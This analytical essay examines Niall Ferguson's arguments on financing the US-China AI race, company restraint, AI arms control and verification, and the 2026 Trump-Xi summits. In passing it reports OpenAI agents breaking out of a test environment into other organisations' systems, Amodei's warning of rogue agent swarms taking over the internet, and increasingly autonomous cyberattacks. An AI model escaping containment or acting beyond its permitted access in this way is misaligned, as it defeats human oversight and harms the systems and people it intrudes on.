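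The United States had also passed the limit before, from 1790 to 1809 and again in the 1920s, and became more powerful afterwards. Both periods are fair exceptions. Ferguson allows for countries that win so completely that they can slash their armies, which covers the 1920s, and in the earlier period the United States was not yet a great power. He also calls the limit "a useful indicator" and says that countries can reverse course. The law is sensible in that modest form, but no one can use it to work out how long the United States can afford to compete in AI.

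### Debt in one's own currency

Watt objects that Ferguson mixes up money and real resources. Workers, steel and electricity used for one purpose can't be used for another. Debt is a financial claim, and the United States owes its debt in dollars, which it issues itself. Watt agrees that American finances are worrying and need correcting, but denies that they are "a crushing burden" on a country that issues its own currency.

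Ferguson had conceded part of this in 2025. He wrote that a government whose debts are in a currency it controls can inflate them away, and is better placed than one that owes gold or foreign money.

The historical cases mostly support Watt. Habsburg Spain had to find silver, the Ottomans borrowed from Europeans in European currencies, and Britain tied the pound to gold again from 1925 to 1931. Revolutionary France did print its own money, which caused ruinous inflation. Inflation is also the real limit on a country like the United States. It can always pay its creditors, but if it does so with new money while the economy is already busy, prices rise, and voters dislike that about as much as they dislike taxes.

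Watt is right that the United States won't go bankrupt in the way Spain did. But he doesn't fully answer Ferguson's political claim that Congress will squeeze defence spending as interest takes a growing share of the budget, because that can happen whatever currency the government borrows in.

Applied to AI, his distinction means that the essay's section on electricity matters more than its section on debt, because Washington can create dollars but not transformers or power lines. AI might also ease the debt problem. Ferguson writes in the 2025 paper that debt can become explosive when the real interest rate exceeds the economy's real growth rate. If AI raises growth enough, it will relieve American finances instead of straining them as expected. But it could also raise interest rates, as companies compete with the Treasury for lenders, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

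### One race or several?

All of this assumes that there is a race to pay for. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl argues that the two countries are not on one path to one finish line. Schmidt (2025), Ferguson's co-author, had come close to saying so in *How the U.S. Can Lead*, where he described the race as "multiple overlapping contests". His joint essay with Ferguson also contains evidence for this view. According to Schock's summary, it puts the United States about six months ahead in chatbots and China ahead in robots, with the Americans selling expensive closed models and the Chinese giving theirs away.

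If Kahl is right, the question of who can finance the race has no single answer. Training the world's best model costs a fortune, but putting a good one to work in factories and hospitals costs much less. The writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that this kind of use may decide the contest. A country could then fall behind in building the most advanced models and still do well, which would make the trilemma less severe.

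Kahl's objection applies to Ferguson, even though Ferguson wants the race restrained. In his June paper, Ferguson described two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, with only money and physics to slow them. His fear that China will strike first makes sense only if a lead in AI is worth a war. If the race has no finish line, Xi has less to lose by waiting. Ferguson has a good reply, which is that leaders act on what they believe. If Washington and Beijing both think they are racing for dominance, they can stumble into a crisis even if dominance is unattainable.

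Because of that reply, it matters who spreads the belief. Two researchers, He and Heeks, have examined how people justify and challenge the "AI cold war" story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the story's history to the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired and the article calls "stacked with industry insiders". In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". Ferguson is part of this history, since he had urged the cold war idea on Schmidt.

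In August 2026 Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, published a more pointed criticism, that the story of an AI race shields technology firms from regulation. A company can answer almost any proposed rule by saying that China will win if Washington adopts it. This is a serious objection to people who want to win the race, including Schmidt in his earlier role. It mostly doesn't apply to Ferguson, who complains in the June paper that nobody meaningfully regulates either race, and who joined Klaassen and Schmidt in proposing limits on dangerous models. But it does apply to his rhetoric, since a lobbyist can quote his warnings about losing to China and leave out the part about restraint.

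Ferguson does not welcome every call to slow down, either. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to "pace the frontier", and rivals quickly agreed. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) called this "the nonrational decision" and took the sudden agreement as a bad sign.

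## Slowing AI down while competing with China

In 2023 Ferguson took the dangers of AI seriously but expected every proposal for stopping it to fail. In 2026 he made proposals of his own.

*The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, Ferguson's April 2023 column for Bloomberg, responded to two calls to halt or pause AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written in Time magazine that if anybody built a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. He wanted a complete, worldwide moratorium. An open letter with more than 15,000 signatories, including Elon Musk, asked only for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than the best then available.

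Ferguson judged both ideas by the history of nuclear and biological weapons. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970. A convention against biological weapons took effect in 1975, but the Soviets broke it. Ferguson concluded that six months was too short to achieve much and that a full freeze had "about as much chance of success as the Baruch Plan". He thought private companies made a freeze even less likely, since they had produced 32 significant models and universities only three.

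In 2023 Ferguson worried mainly about manipulation. He thought people would use language models for propaganda until whole societies went mad, and he expected a flood of deepfakes in the 2024 election. He mentioned China as a competitor in AI only when he quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked whether Chinese companies would pause too. Ferguson also wrote that AI did not threaten his livelihood, but by June 2026 he found it "quite plausible" that he was the equivalent of a horse in the mid-twentieth century.

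Ferguson has changed his mind about restraint less than it seems. In the 2023 column he wrote that efforts to control nuclear weapons had at most limited the number of countries that had them and, eventually, shrunk the superpowers' arsenals, and he now wants roughly the same for AI.

### Five families

In his June 2026 paper, Ferguson says that about five American companies are racing each other on AI while the United States races China. He lists nine constraints on AI, including the electricity supply and the number of elite engineers, but not regulation. The federal centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, which he says is less than a senior researcher earns at a top company.

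Ferguson compares the AI companies to the five families in *The Godfather*, who fight over the lucrative new narcotics market while the government is too weak to restrain them. He thinks Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations, was really a threat to Anthropic's rivals, though it looked altruistic. He wonders whether Dario Amodei is Michael Corleone, the clean-cut son who wins the war between the families.

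The mafia comparison explains well why no company stops by itself, but it gives less reason for optimism about how such contests end. Ferguson says the mafia wars went on until the trials of the mid-1980s, which broke up the Commission, the committee where the bosses settled their disputes. Prosecutors treated the Commission as a criminal enterprise, though it is the closest mafia parallel to the agreement Ferguson wants among AI companies.

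Ferguson proposes one remedy for each race. He says the companies should make a "binding agreement" to "stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public" when criminals, lunatics and adversaries are certain to use them. He says the models "are not a consumer product" and that companies should never have sold them as cheap chatbot subscriptions. He wants the United States and China to move to détente, based on an arms control agreement that extends to AI, and to use their duopoly to create "a non-proliferation regime for Mythos-level models", similar to the nuclear one. He expects détente to help with the race between the companies too, because calmer relations with China would give the companies less reason to behave like gangsters.

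The company agreement would limit what companies release but not stop them from building more powerful models. Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the public, as Ferguson asks every company to do with such models. By his own account, Mythos still threatened its rivals and can hardly have reassured Xi. The agreement might keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese official who worries about what the Americans have in their laboratories.

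Controlling the release of models is still a sensible place to start. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* points out that companies' decisions about releasing models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction, and can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. Ferguson's October essay with Klaassen and Schmidt is more specific than the June proposal about which models to restrict. According to IPP评论's summary, the three suggest thresholds for release and limits on models whose capabilities cross a line in areas such as cyberattack and biological design, and they admit that supervision would be difficult. This is more practical than the earlier proposal, because a company could still release a better translator or tutor. But a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, so a limit on one may hold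 back the other.

### Kissinger's last cause

Ferguson credits Kissinger with the idea of AI arms control. In his first essay on AI, in 2018, Kissinger warned that the achievements of the Enlightenment might "go the way of the Incas". In 2021 he published *The Age of AI* with Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Ferguson says Kissinger recommended AI arms control on his last foreign trip, to Beijing in July 2023, when he was 100. That October, a month before he died, he and Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*.

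The title of Ferguson's paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, echoes Kissinger's 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. Kissinger argued in that book that the threat of all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible. Ferguson accepts that critics found the book flawed but thinks Kissinger identified the right problem. He wishes somebody with Kissinger's breadth would write the equivalent for AI.

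Kissinger helped negotiate the SALT I agreement of 1972, which froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then added thousands of warheads. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way if, for example, it limited the size of training runs but developers learned to train more capable models within that limit.

### Anthropic's lead and the call to slow down

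In May 2026, Anthropic called for a 12-to-24-month lead over China, which is close to the opposite of Ferguson's détente. To secure that lead, the company wanted the US government to keep its export controls and clamp down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's better model.

Four months later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, describes it as a 3,800-word essay warning that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and let in outside evaluators. He also wanted common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

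Anthropic's two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a company two years ahead of its Chinese rivals can lose a year and still be first. But if the slowdown starts once America has locked in its lead, Beijing could reasonably see it as a way of keeping that lead. The magazine Current Affairs makes a similar objection to Amodei's idea of an "entente" of democracies, comparing it to the alliances that turned a local conflict into a world war in 1914. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, accepts that Anthropic's warning is serious but does not want it used as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

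In his September 23 column, Ferguson mocks the sudden enthusiasm for slowing down but accepts the reason for it. He says readers needn't pay much heed to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, or even to Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He says Anthropic used to raise money with such talk. But he takes seriously the recent evidence of what the models can do in pursuit of an objective, and thinks this is the real reason Anthropic wants to slow down. He cites the company's June report that cyberattacks were becoming more autonomous.

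Ferguson is careless with one piece of evidence in the column. He asked five chatbots for the probability that AI would kill everyone within ten years, and wrote that their own estimates ranged from below 10% to above 50%. Only four gave their own estimates, and the highest was about 10%. The 50% came from Gemini, which only reported the range of researchers' estimates.

Ferguson also quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, who distrusts the campaign. Sacks says Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, want antitrust law suspended so that they "can form a cartel", and want evaluators who will police their competitors. He calls this "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He thinks both companies fear enormous lawsuits if their models enable a major cyberattack, and that they are free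 to slow down without asking for anything in return.

The cartel charge applies even more to Ferguson's plan than to Amodei's, because Ferguson wants all the leading companies to agree to keep their best products off the market. But Sacks's advice does not account for the race, since a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to those that didn't. A government could address both problems by writing the release rules itself and applying them to newcomers and incumbents alike. Ferguson knows the American precedents, such as the institute that every nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Yet he does not decide who should enforce his agreement, and writes only that "either Michael Corleone or 'the Feds'" must bring order. The choice matters a great deal because a dominant company would write rules that suit itself.

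### Would Beijing bargain from behind?

Ferguson concedes that the Soviets were not ready to discuss arms limits until they had caught up with the Americans in strategic forces. But he argues that China should want to talk now because it is behind, and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. In the same paper, he says that being behind also tempts China to seize control of Taiwan's chips. Both claims can be true, because a frightened government may look for safety in a treaty or in a war. Ferguson thinks that for Xi to choose a treaty, the United States must restrain itself, and he sees little sign that it will.

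The Baruch Plan is an awkward precedent for Ferguson. In 1946 the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable, as China is in his account, and it still rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. A weaker power will suspect that any freeze is meant to keep it permanently behind.

Other episodes from the first Cold War support Ferguson's argument better. Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while it was still behind the United States in strategic weapons. Neither treaty capped the superpowers' own arsenals. Ferguson's regime for Mythos-level models could work the same way, since Washington and Beijing both have reason to keep such models away from terrorists and criminals, whoever is ahead. China would insist on the right to a Mythos of its own, and the word "duopoly" suggests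 that Ferguson would grant it. But such a regime would leave the American lead intact, along with the fear that he thinks could start a war. Limits on the two countries' own models would do more to reduce that fear, but Moscow accepted limits on its own arsenal only once it had caught up.

Washington may be even harder to persuade. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a much weaker agreement, under which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. He points out that if a big enough lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the country behind may welcome advance notice, but the leader has no incentive to take part. Ferguson replies that the United States can't afford an uncontrolled arms race and that its failure to reopen the Strait of Hormuz showed the limits of its power. These are good reasons for restraint, but they won't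 persuade a president who thinks the United States is winning the race.

Sebastian Mallaby suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, because the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. If he is right, Anthropic's lead is part of the danger, and an agreement should become easier as China catches up. The Korean War is a reason for doubt, because it began less than a year after the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb.

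### How to check a promise about software

In early 1963, Daley writes, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they were also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

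AI also leaves some physical traces. Data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide, and an agreement could require their operators to keep records of how they use their chips. Special hardware might even make it possible to prove what a chip had been doing without revealing how the company trained its model. Daley warns that closer inspection reveals more secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves doubts about compliance, which opponents of the agreement at home can use to demand closer inspection.

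A ban on releasing certain models to the public would be fairly easy to check, because a Chinese official could spot a violation by buying a subscription. Limits on what a model can do are much harder to check, because records of chip use show how much computing a company did, but not whether the resulting model can hack a bank. Somebody would have to test the model, and Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, says neither country has tools that can confidently establish whether a model is safe. He would start with investment in verification and narrow technical exchanges, for instance on how to test more models and keep them from escaping their test environments. Even these steps are delicate, because both governments fear helping a rival.

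The Biological Weapons Convention, which Ferguson mentioned in 2023, may be a closer precedent for an agreement to slow AI than the nuclear treaties. It had no inspection system, and the Soviets cheated for years. Like a sample of a germ, a copy of an AI model is small enough to hide and can be used to make more.

This also makes proliferation harder to stop. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can watch the plants that make them, but there is no similar checkpoint for open-weight models. If Anthropic is right about how soon others will match Mythos, Ferguson's regime would have to be working by the end of 2027.

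For now, an agreement between the United States and China could probably bind most of the AI developers who matter, because nearly all of them answer to Washington or Beijing. Ferguson counts only one real European AI company, France's Mistral. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A ban on publishing the strongest models would reduce the influence China gains this way, while American companies that sell access to closed models would lose little. Beijing would want something in return, most obviously chips.

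Other countries would also want something in return for leaving the best models to two superpowers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb, but Ferguson does not say what the equivalent would be for AI. Vashistha (2026) already objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how AI is built and governed.

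### What the summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Ferguson doubted that the first summit, in Beijing in May, had done much to reassure Xi. Before the second, American and Chinese officials met in New York and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. The need for it was plain after July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. Singer expects such incidents to cross borders eventually.

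At the Washington summit on September 25, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They made no binding agreement. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control".

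They met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump nevertheless opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But such a promise is easy to make and almost impossible to check, and an officer who approves a computer's targets without reading them would satisfy it.

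None of this limits the development or release of any model, so it falls well short of what Ferguson proposed in June. Still, the first détente also began modestly. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents, and eight months later they signed SALT I. An alert system for AI could likewise lead to further agreements, although by 1971 the Soviets had roughly caught up with the Americans in nuclear arms.

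Chips are the bigger obstacle. In September Greer said that export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that remained. As long as Washington won't discuss export controls, it has little to offer Beijing in exchange for keeping China's strongest models unpublished.
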